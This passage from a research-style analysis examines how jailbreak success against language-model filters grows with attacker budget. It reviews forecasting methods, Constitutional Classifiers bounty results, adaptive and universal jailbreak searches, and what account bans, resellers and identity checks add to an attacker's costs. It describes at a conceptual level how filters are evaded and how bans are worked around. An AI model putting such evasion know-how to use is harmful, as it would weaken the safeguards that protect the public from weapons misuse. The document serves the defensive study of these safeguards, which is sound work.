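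This objection is convincing for Biroli's own data, which came from random changes to the prompt. It doesn't settle what happens with GCG or AutoDAN, which Biroli's model excludes. Both explanations predict what Halder and colleagues saw, because a stronger attack also makes the hardest request on a fixed list break sooner. Repeating their experiment with many more requests would help distinguish the two explanations.

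The distinction hardly matters for some defenders. If a developer is guarding a short, fixed list of dangerous answers, one request is the hardest to jailbreak. An attacker who can make several times the number of attempts that request typically withstands will probably get every answer on the list, whatever the average was earlier.

### Predicting a large budget from a small test

If the spread of *p* determines the curve, a tester can estimate the spread from a modest number of attempts and calculate the rest of the curve. Feng and colleagues' method, SABER, does this by assuming that *p* follows a beta distribution, which covers values between zero and one and can take many shapes depending on its two parameters, *α* and *β*. Near zero, its density is proportional to *p*^(*α*−1), so *α* corresponds to the exponent *b*.

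The tester first makes *n* attempts on every request and counts the successes. A fitting procedure then finds the *α* and *β* that make those counts most likely. The version that usually worked best keeps only *α* and starts from the success rate already measured:

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(*n*/*N*)^*α*

Suppose that an attack breaks 40% of requests within 100 attempts and that *α* is 0.4. The unbroken share, initially 60%, is multiplied by about 0.4 for every tenfold increase in attempts, so the forecast is 76% broken at 1,000 attempts and 90% at 10,000. The result is fairly sensitive to *α*. At 10,000 attempts, an *α* of 0.3 would leave 15% of requests unbroken, while an *α* of 0.5 would leave 6%.

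To test SABER, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts per request, drew 100 of them at random, and used those to predict ASR@1000. Across twelve combinations of attack, target model and grader, the mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The baseline used the observed share of successes as the true *p*, so it predicted that a request with no success in 100 attempts would never succeed. SABER allows for a range of small probabilities in that case, which accounts for most of its advantage.

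The largest error was still about six percentage points. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini with one of the graders, SABER predicted an attack success rate of 82.5%, but the true rate was 88.6%. It therefore predicted that attacks would fail on 17.5% of requests, when they failed on only 11.4%. Feng and colleagues say their remaining errors tend to be underestimates, which are the dangerous kind of error for a defender.

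SABER also explains why, by the fifteenth attempt on GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes had overtaken the model trained to write jailbreaks. The fitted distributions imply first-attempt success rates of about 27% for the trained model and 15% for random changes. But the trained model tended either to succeed quickly or to keep failing, so its *α* was only 0.16, compared with 0.37 for random changes. By 1,000 attempts, the trained model had succeeded on 75% of the requests and random changes on 93%.

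The beta distribution is a convenient assumption that passed statistical checks in nine of the twelve combinations. Feng and colleagues think the poor fits came from an unusually large number of requests for which jailbreak attempts almost always or almost never succeeded. Forecasts for those combinations were still reasonably accurate, but they extended only to ten times the test budget.

Biroli extrapolated further, from 100 attempts to 10,000, on two small Qwen models. On one of them, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Biroli's statistical model allows the exponent to change in this way. It gives each request a fixed barrier to a harmful answer, adds a random barrier for each altered version of the prompt, and describes the whole set of requests with five numbers. Its predictions of the share of requests still unbroken were off by a factor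 of at most about 1.2 under three ways of grading. The beta distribution was off by factors of about 1.3 to 2, and a plain power law by factors of 1.4 to 20.

If this drift also occurs in larger models, a forecast with a fixed exponent will underestimate attack success, and by more at larger budgets. Feng and colleagues report underestimates consistent with this, and the power-law forecasts of Hughes and colleagues were also too low where final success was high. It would be sensible to treat a fixed-exponent forecast as closer to a lower bound than to a central estimate, at least for attacks that make random changes.

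Feng and colleagues have released SABER as a public software package. It predicts ASR@N with a confidence interval and estimates how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a chosen success rate. In three examples, breaking 95% of requests took 484, 320 and 223 attempts, compared with predictions of 466, 382 and 197. Their results also suggest how to divide a limited testing budget. With about 800 attempts, making ten on each of 80 requests gave a smaller error than making five on each of 159 or twenty on each of 40.

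### Forecasting failures that a test has not produced

SABER needs some successful attacks, and a developer testing a well-defended model before release may have none. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) made forecasts for this situation by measuring how close the model came to failing.

Jones and colleagues worked with fixed prompts, which they call queries. A query that the model refuses on every trial may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer, because language models generate words partly at random. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Anyone who can read the probabilities that a model assigns to each word can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer, even if it would appear only once in a million samples.

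Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method extrapolates from those. It converts each probability *q* into a score, −log(−log *q*), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. It then fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts such a line for many kinds of distribution. Extending the line gives an estimate of the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries.

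If *q* is the probability that a query produces the harmful answer, −log *q* for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the line predicts a probability of 10^−8 for the worst of 100 queries and 10^−6 for the worst of 1,000. Then −log₁₀ *q* falls from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. The next two tenfold increases take it to 4.5 and about 3.4, so the worst of 100,000 queries would produce the harmful answer about once in 2,400 samples. A test that sampled each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers.

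Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each, and the team compared forecasts from small subsets with the results for up to 90,000 queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of each before post-training. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query probability 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for an alternative that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

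These forecasts are good enough to warn a developer that a failure is likely to appear at scale, but too imprecise to certify that one won't. Most of them also concern the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but doesn't count answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and searched them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

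The same method can help decide how to use compute in an attack. Jones and colleagues used it to forecast whether a fixed compute budget would achieve more with many queries from a less capable model or fewer from a more capable one. Their forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. Where the two options differed more than a hundredfold in worst-query probability, accuracy rose to 79%.

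### What breaks a forecast

All the formulas for ASR@N multiply the chances that single attempts fail, which is valid only if the attempts are independent. Sending the same altered prompt again isn't an independent attempt. In Biroli's fits, the returns from sampling more answers to one altered prompt started to diminish at around 6 answers on Qwen2.5-3B and 15 on Gemma 2 9B. A tester who counted 1,000 answers to ten prompts as 1,000 attempts would underestimate the success rate of an attacker who varied every prompt. The Best-of-N data also depart slightly from the assumption, because Hughes and colleagues sent attempts in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success. Schaeffer and colleagues, who explain this problem, expect it to have only a minor effect on their own results.

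Adaptive attacks cause a more serious problem, because *p* rises as the attacker learns. If *p* for a request is one in 10,000, then 5,000 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 39% of the time. If the attacker learned enough to double *p* after every thousand attempts, the figure would be about 95%. A universal jailbreak is the extreme case, since finding one raises *p* for most requests in a domain at once, and the old curve no longer applies. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on defences that had reported attack success rates near zero show how inaccurate a forecast from a fixed attack can be. Neither SABER nor Jones and colleagues' method covers attackers who adapt.

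Patches have the opposite effect. Suppose a request has a *p* of one in a thousand, and after 500 attempts the developer updates a filter and cuts *p* tenfold. The chance of at least one success in the full thousand attempts would then be 42% instead of 63%. A curve measured on a frozen model doesn't capture the effect of updates, which could also make some requests easier, so each new version of a defence needs a new measurement.

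A forecast also fails if the attacker's requests differ from the tester's. Feng and colleagues found that using a random half of their requests raised the mean error only from 1.7 to 2.1 points, but a random half has the same mix of subjects and difficulty as the whole. An attacker asking about pathogens may face a very different spread of *p* from that in a general benchmark. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source.

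Finally, if a test produces no successes, the likelihood calculation in SABER cannot estimate *α*, and the data are consistent with almost any forecast. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts on each of 159 requests and all 15,900 fail. At 95% confidence, the average *p* could still be as high as 0.00019. Making 10,000 attempts on each request would break about 85% of them if every request had that value, and none if every *p* were zero. A tester with access to the model's word probabilities can narrow that range by measuring them, as Jones and colleagues did. Otherwise the tester has to make more attempts or use a stronger attack.

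## Testing whether filters hold as attackers spend more

Tests of a strong filter tend to produce one success or none in hundreds of thousands of attempts, and these forecasts work worst with such data. Developers have therefore relied on paying skilled people to try to break their filters. The most detailed public results come from two generations of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Their implications for a richer attacker depend mostly on who attacked the filters and how the testers counted success.

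### Building and tuning a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first generation of these filters. The developer starts with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the filter should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list might include explaining high-school chemistry, and the blocked list might include purifying restricted chemicals. A language model that has not been trained to refuse requests then writes questions and answers in every category. The developer translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the filter learns to recognise the same content in different forms. A language model also generates new attacks. The developer adds harmless examples from contractors to help keep the filter from blocking too much, then trains language models to separate the harmful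 material from the rest.

The first generation used two classifiers. One read the prompt. The other read the answer as the model wrote it and estimated, after each token, the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. The system stopped the answer when that estimate passed a threshold. It could not take back text that the user had already seen, so one high estimate at any point settled the matter. The team trained the output classifier to suit this, using the prediction

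*p*_*T* = (1 − *ω*) *s*_*T* + *ω* max(*s*_1, …, *s*_*T*)

where *s*_*T* is the classifier's score after token *T* and *ω* rises from 0 to 1 during training. Early on, every token's score contributes, which keeps the learning stable. Later, only the highest score so far matters, as it does in the deployed filter.

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. One limit allowed the false-positive rate to rise by at most half a percentage point on a public collection of multi-turn conversations. Larger classifiers caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate, but they cost more to run.

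Making a filter more robust can greatly increase refusals. An early prototype tuned for robustness refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai. A later version, covering only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. When Anthropic tested that version on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded without the filter and 4.4% with it. When the team applied the same improved method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, the refusal rate was about 1.74%, so covering more subjects also increased refusals.

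Developers keep adjusting this balance after release. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around harmful requests, which means that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that after an update two months after launch, the system sent about 85% fewer biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cyber abilities, although its filters produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. A large fall in false positives can come from a more accurate filter or from a looser one, and testers can only find out which by attacking the system again. A published test result therefore applies to the settings that the testers attacked, which may not be the ones in use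 a few months later.

### Paying people to break the first generation

Sharma and colleagues first tested the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. They invited 405 people to a bounty programme, and about 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about weapons. They estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% range 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an undefended model gives. When answers had to match the undefended model's detail, no report contained more than five.

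Many of the better reports exploited the grading more than the filter. Participants reworded a question until it looked nearly harmless, or got the model to write at such length that enough of the expected terms appeared somewhere in the answer. The questions also varied widely in difficulty, as the requests in the Best-of-N experiments did. Only four reports contained an adequate answer to the hardest question, while more than thirty contained one to the easiest. These results show that people find it hard to break a filter that blocks almost half of all requests, but no company could sell a service that refused so many.

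For a week in February 2025, anyone could attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with filters against chemical-weapons questions. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part in this public challenge, in more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One of them had a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question. Another had one that Anthropic considered borderline, because it needed changes for some questions and required feeding the model parts of one answer. The other two participants' jailbreaks did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

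The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out to learn this. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week and did not investigate people who repeatedly set it off.

In other respects, winning the contest was harder than a determined attack on a real product would be. Participants spent about 11 hours each on average. Anthropic paid out $55,000, or roughly $15 per hour of effort, much less than a well-funded group could pay skilled people.

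All four successes came in the last two days, which would happen less than 1% of the time if every day offered the same chance. Some of the delay was unavoidable, since participants had to pass eight levels and Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day. Still, the timing fits participants learning how the filter behaves much better than it fits a constant chance of success per attempt.

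### From two classifiers to one combined system

Further testing of the first-generation design revealed two general weaknesses. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through a longer, harmless-looking text. Others got the model to answer in disguised language, which the output classifier could not interpret without the prompt. In response, Cunningham and colleagues made three changes to the design and paid people to attack the system after each one.

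The first change was to replace the separate prompt and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges each answer alongside its prompt. A coded answer is much easier to recognise when the classifier can also see the instructions for the code. The exchange classifier used a larger model to read the answers, so it took about 50% more compute to run than the two classifiers it replaced.

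To reduce compute, the team put a classifier about a third the size of the main one in front of it. This small classifier screened all traffic and sent about 10% on to the main one. A false alarm at this stage leads only to a second check, so the small classifier can flag traffic much more readily than one that refuses requests directly. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut compute to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used.

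The last change replaced the low-compute classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of signals the guarded model already produces internally as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, adds about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. When an exchange goes on to the separate classifier, the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

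The probe also helped with robustness. On recorded jailbreak attempts, its scores correlated less with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Two layers slow an attacker most when their failures are close to independent, so a detector that relies on different evidence adds more protection than a second filter of the same kind.

The team measured robustness mainly by the number of serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. A serious vulnerability was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an undefended model gave.

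| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Relative running cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

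The clearest improvement is in running cost. The final system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, down from about 24% if the first-generation design added as much as the version Sharma and colleagues measured. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the first-generation design had a rate of only 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

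### How secure the improvement is

The measured rate of serious vulnerabilities fell by almost three-quarters between the first design and the last, but the drop could be due to chance because the final figure is based on a single vulnerability. If the attempts were independent, the 95% range for the final system would be about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand. That range includes the first design's measured rate of 0.0187, which has its own range of about 0.010 to 0.032.

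The two tests found 14 vulnerabilities in total. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the final system's test would have found at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time. If that test kept finding vulnerabilities at the measured rate, it would need about 1.6 million attempts, eight times as many as it received, before the two ranges stopped overlapping.

The final test produced no universal jailbreak, but this is even weaker evidence of progress. In 695,000 attempts on the first-generation design, participants found four attacks that got the model to answer all eight questions. At that rate, the final test's 198,000 attempts would produce about one such attack on average, and none roughly a third of the time.

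The evidence is better for judging prompts and answers together, which all three newer systems do. Combined, they had eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first design's rate. If nothing had improved, a gap at least that large in their favour would arise by chance between 4% and 5% of the time.

Changes to the bounty programme complicate all these comparisons. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants practice questions with their grading criteria, which should have made attacks easier. It also moved rewards towards universal jailbreaks, raising the maximum to $35,000 and paying less for partial ones. Participants no longer had to use credits for their attempts, so they may have sent more careless ones. That would lower the number of vulnerabilities per thousand attempts even if the filter were no stronger.

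The number of hours is also hard to interpret. The person who found the only serious vulnerability in the final system reported that it took 30 hours, and the average for the two-stage system was 33 hours. But participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system in total, and the 30-hour figure leaves out everyone who failed. An attacker who doesn't know which approach will work, and can't hire the person who succeeded, should expect to need closer to the total.

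Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system without finding a universal jailbreak, but outside experts broke the same system with automated tools, as Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote. This is the strongest reason to distrust the bounty counts, because it shows that a rate measured on bounty participants is not an upper limit for better-equipped attackers. It does not prove that the same experts could break the final system, which has a different first stage.

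### The fixed cost of a universal jailbreak

Counting successes per thousand attempts suits attacks like Best-of-N, which have to start again for each request. A universal jailbreak can be reused once it is found, so the search cost per answer depends on how many answers the attacker wants.

Suppose an attacker wants *m* answers. If each takes an average of *N* attempts at a price of *c*, separate searches cost *mNc*. If finding a universal jailbreak costs *F*, and it then works with probability *s* each time the attacker uses it, the total is about

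*F* + *mc*/*s*

Suppose getting past a filter takes 10,000 attempts per request, and a universal jailbreak takes 200,000 attempts to find and works half the time. For ten answers, searching separately for each one takes fewer attempts, 100,000 against about 200,000. The two methods break even at about 20 answers. For 1,000 answers, separate searches would take ten million attempts and the universal jailbreak about 202,000, or roughly 200 per answer. If the finder shares or sells the jailbreak, other people can use it without repeating the search.

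The first success therefore matters far more to a defender than the rate of later ones. An attacker as skilled as the bounty participants would need about 198,000 attempts on average to find one serious vulnerability. The 95% range around that estimate is about 36,000 to nearly eight million. An organisation deciding whether such a filter is good enough against a given budget therefore has to plan with an estimate of the attempts needed that is known only to within a factor of 200.

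A simple calculation by Sharma and colleagues shows why developers accept some isolated failures but still worry about universal jailbreaks. They treat making a weapon as a series of steps, each requiring help from the AI model. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to at most six of ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of detailed help at each step. The chance of getting it at all ten steps would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak that works 95% of the time, it would be about 60%. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, and the researchers offer it only as an illustration. An attacker could also rephrase a question or look up a missing step elsewhere.

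The value of a jailbreak also depends on how good the answers are. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the kind that had beaten the first-generation filter, Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions dropped from 74.2% to 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. That loss appears to shrink as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 28 jailbreaks lowered Haiku 4.5's benchmark performance by 33.1% on average but that of Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, by only 7.7%.

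The attacker can spread the attempts used to find a jailbreak over more answers only while the jailbreak works. If the developer blocks it after the attacker in the example above has obtained ten answers, each answer has taken about 20,000 attempts, twice as many as with separate searches.

### Adaptation and volume

Attackers with a larger budget can make more attempts of the same kind, or use the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones. These approaches can give very different results against the same defence. Hughes and colleagues tried 10,000 random variations of each request against circuit breaking and succeeded on only 52% of requests. Nasr and colleagues attacked the same defence with a language model trained on the target's responses and succeeded on 100% of requests from the same public collection. The two experiments may differ in details such as grading.

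Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in the other defences they tested. Two, which rely on carefully placed instructions to the model, let through as little as 1% of a fixed list of attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. Another, which trains the model on examples of attacks, let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. In each case the low figure came from attacks that the defence's designers could already have known about.

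Four of the twelve defences were filters. The automated attack got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful inputs looked so ordinary that a filter could not have blocked them without significantly more false positives. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters did not solve the problem, but they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

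These results do not apply directly to a system like Constitutional Classifiers. Most of the four filters were small classifiers trained on known attacks and harmless prompts. The tests used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads for someone else, so the harmful request could look like a routine office task. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attack the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which lets an attacker tell which failed attempts came closer. A hosted service normally reveals only whether it blocked the request, so an attacker learns much more slowly.

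In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated search that had found universal jailbreaks for two deployed filters. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the search used about $330 and 660,000 queries against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about $210 and 800,000 queries against OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. The search took months of research to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans. Blind resampling failed entirely in the paper's comparison.

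The Best-of-N curve therefore does not necessarily apply to filters. A filter that has learned to recognise harmful content in many forms may block every random variation of a clearly harmful request. A tester who tried only such variations would record no successes, however many attempts they made, and might conclude that the filter would withstand any budget, even though an adaptive search could still break it.

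More attempts still help, but mainly because they give an adaptive attacker more to learn from. People can learn more from each attempt than the automated search did. Bounty participants found one universal jailbreak for every 174,000 attempts on the first-generation design, about a quarter of the number AISI's search needed against Anthropic's filter. This comparison is approximate because the filter versions may have differed. But the automated search replaced thousands of hours of human effort with a few hundred dollars of computing, after the months it took to invent.

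This makes the attacker's budget hard to express as a single number. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues that safety tests should report how much computation an attack uses, instead of only its success within a fixed number of queries. It borrows this idea from older branches of security, where the "work factor" is the effort needed to break a system. This would improve comparisons of automated attacks, since two attacks with the same number of queries can use very different amounts of computation. But it would make the search against Anthropic's filter look almost free. If computing had been ten times cheaper, the attackers would have saved about $300, a trivial sum beside the salaries for months of research. Cheaper computing would have helped them much more if it had also paid for AI systems able to do that research. It would not have given them accounts that could set off a filter hundreds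 of thousands of times without getting banned.

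## Working out what rate limits and account bans add to the cost

AISI's search cost so little partly because nobody closed the accounts it ran on. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that repeated flags on a standard account would probably lead to a ban. (A flag is a filter's record that a request or answer looked harmful.) The $330 therefore leaves out whatever an ordinary attacker would have to spend on accounts.

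Rate limits, bans, batch-level monitoring and identity checks all affect that spending. An identity check ties an account to a person or company, so a banned user can't simply open another one.

### A cap on its own

If a developer allows each account 50 requests a minute, the 660,000 attempts in AISI's search against Anthropic's filter would take about nine days on one account and just over two hours on 100. An adaptive search can't send every attempt at once, but it can test many variants in parallel. If the developer takes no other measures, the attacker keeps all 100 accounts and can use them for the next search.

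With a much lower cap of 50 requests a day, the search would take one account 36 years and 100 accounts about four months. But people who run AI agents all day send far more requests than that, so a developer could apply such a cap only narrowly, for example to new accounts or to a few dangerous subjects. The cap would delay the attacker, which helps only if the developer notices the search and responds.

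### What a ban adds

Suppose the filter flags a share *f* of the attacker's attempts, and the developer closes an account after *m* flags. Each account then yields about *m*/*f* attempts, and a search of *N* attempts uses up about *Nf*/*m* accounts. If each attempt costs *c* and each account costs *a*, the total is

*N*(*c* + *af*/*m*)

AISI's search cost about $0.0005 per attempt. If the filter flagged half the attempts and the developer closed each account at 50 flags, an account would last for 100 attempts and the search would need 6,600 accounts. At $5 each, the accounts would cost $33,000, a hundred times as much as the queries. Making queries ten times cheaper would then cut the attacker's total cost by less than 1%.

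All three values are assumptions. Half is a plausible share of flags for this search, which deliberately chose test inputs that the filter blocked only some of the time. The number of flags is a guess. Anthropic lists "repeated violations" of its usage policy among its grounds for a ban, without giving a number. Changing one assumption at a time moves the result a long way:

| Assumption changed | Attempts per account | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts |
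|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6,600 | $33,000 |
| Ban after 5 flags | 10 | 66,000 | $330,000 |
| Filter flags 5% of attempts | 1,000 | 660 | $3,300 |
| Account costs $0.25 | 100 | 6,600 | $1,650 |
| Account costs $200 | 100 | 6,600 | $1,320,000 |

Accounts cost more than queries in every row. With the first two assumptions unchanged, the price of an account would have to fall to five cents for the two costs to be equal.

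The calculation also assumes that bans take effect immediately, and this assumption matters more than any value in the table. At 50 requests a minute, the attacker raises 50 flags in two minutes. If the developer then takes an hour to close the account, the attacker can make another 3,000 attempts, and the whole search needs only 213 accounts, for about $1,065. If the developer takes a day, ten accounts are enough. The rate limit is valuable during this delay because it limits how many attempts the attacker can make. With a one-hour delay, cutting the cap from 50 requests a minute to five would raise the cost of accounts to $8,250.

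An attacker who learns nothing from failures and succeeds with probability *p* per attempt needs about 1/*p* attempts, and so about *f*/(*mp*) accounts. At the bounty participants' rate of one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, the attacker would need about 1,980 accounts under the same assumptions about flags and bans. The effects of filters and bans multiply. Halving *p* doubles the number of accounts needed, and halving the number of flags before a ban doubles it again.

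A banned attacker keeps what they have learned, so an adaptive search can continue from the same point on another account. Bans also do little once the search has succeeded, because a good universal jailbreak raises few flags or none, and the attacker may need only one account to use it.

### Buying accounts in bulk

Whether $5 per account is a sensible price depends on what a developer requires at sign-up. University of Cambridge researchers tracked the price of getting fake accounts past text-message checks on online platforms. Over the year to July 2025, the average was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID. It was $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. An AI account may also need a working payment method, so these prices are closer to a minimum. Even at $0.08 each, 6,600 accounts would cost $528, which is more than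 AISI spent on queries.

Accounts with a good reputation cost more. *SecuritySnack*, a survey of bulk account sellers by the security company DomainTools, lists Google Ads accounts for £5 to €300. At the top price, 6,600 accounts would cost nearly €2 million.

Criminals also sell access to AI models directly. *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, by 龙玥 (Long Yue), relays a Financial Times interview with John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group. Google's researchers found dark-web sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, which would cut a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some sellers replace a banned account free of charge. They could hardly afford to do that for a customer who lost an account every 100 attempts, so an attacker running a long search would probably have to pay for each replacement.

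The best evidence that attackers can get thousands of accounts comes from companies that wanted to copy a model, not jailbreak it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training data for their own models. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. That is three times as many accounts as the search in the example would use.

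This settles the question of supply, at least for a customer with a company's resources, but it is much weaker evidence about how long accounts would last during a jailbreak search. The three companies mostly asked for help with coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, which filters against weapons and hacking are unlikely to flag. They averaged about 670 exchanges per account. Moonshot, which used only hundreds of accounts for 3.4 million exchanges, must have averaged at least 3,400. An attacker whose requests set off the filter half the time would lose accounts far faster. A reseller would also have good reason to drop such a customer, because the bans would use up accounts it could otherwise sell to harmless users.

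Even so, resold access has become a large business. *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026), in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, puts Anthropic's revenue from grey-market buyers at up to $2.3 billion and describes middlemen constantly looking for replacements for blocked accounts. If the figure is roughly right, closing every resold account would cost Anthropic a lot of money.

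Attackers use these resellers too. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks carried out with AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency said attackers' costs had fallen largely because hacking software was widely available and could run on "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (Programs send requests to a model through an API.) This doesn't show that any attackers used resellers to search for a jailbreak.

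Developers ban so many accounts that a few thousand are hard to notice. Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (January 2026 update) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (July 2026 update). Some of the increase may come from broader counting, because only the two later pages mention breaches of the company's rules on supported countries. The 6,600 accounts in the example would make up about 0.06% of the latest total. A developer that handled each ban separately could close them all without realising that they belonged to a single attack.

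### Looking across accounts

In the distillation campaigns, Anthropic recognised connected accounts by their shared traits. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. It would seem harmless on its own, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

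A jailbreak search should be even easier to recognise, because it sets off the filter often. At the 0.05% rate from Anthropic's trial on real traffic, 660,000 ordinary requests would raise about 330 flags, while a search of the same size with half its attempts flagged would raise 330,000. Davies and colleagues recommend batch-level monitoring for this reason. The developer can also see from the flagged attempts which weakness the attacker is exploiting, and fix the filter before the search finishes.

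The attacker's costs also rise if the developer links accounts. Suppose the attacker runs accounts in groups of 100, and the developer closes a whole group once its accounts have raised 500 flags in total. Each group then yields 1,000 attempts, or ten per account, and the search needs 66,000 accounts instead of 6,600. The attacker could avoid most of this by keeping groups small, but would then need hundreds of separate payment methods and internet connections, and would have to vary the requests enough to hide the link between groups.

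It is uncertain how well this works against a careful attacker. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but the campaign produced more than 13 million exchanges, about twenty times the length of AISI's search. Resellers also spread their accounts across Anthropic's own service and other companies' cloud platforms, so each company may see only part of the pattern, though Anthropic now shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud providers. The NCSC considers current AI hacking tools noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may not be.

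### Making a ban apply to a person

An identity check could raise the price of an account much more than a phone check does. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks that the company is introducing for "a few use cases". An individual has to show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A business also gives its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks users for a government ID and makes no exceptions. If every account needed a different real person, the attacker in the example would have to find 6,600 people.

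*Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Chinese sellers have responded to Claude's identity checks with synthetic documents and stand-ins who open accounts for other people. Attackers can also use stolen accounts, which come with someone else's verified identity. Identity checks therefore add to an attacker's costs but don't make access impossible. Hiring a stand-in for every 100 attempts would still be slow, and each stand-in could become a witness.

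In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (Redwood Research, 2024), Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argued that bans and identity checks could contain catastrophic misuse even if models remained easy to jailbreak. Under their plan, the developer removes dangerous biology from the main model's training data and offers a separate biology model to users who have verified their identity, for example with a passport. Several different AI monitors score every exchange with that model, and human experts read the most suspicious ones. If they find an attempt at bioterrorism, the developer bans the user and reports them to the FBI. The developer also bans users who try to jailbreak the model.

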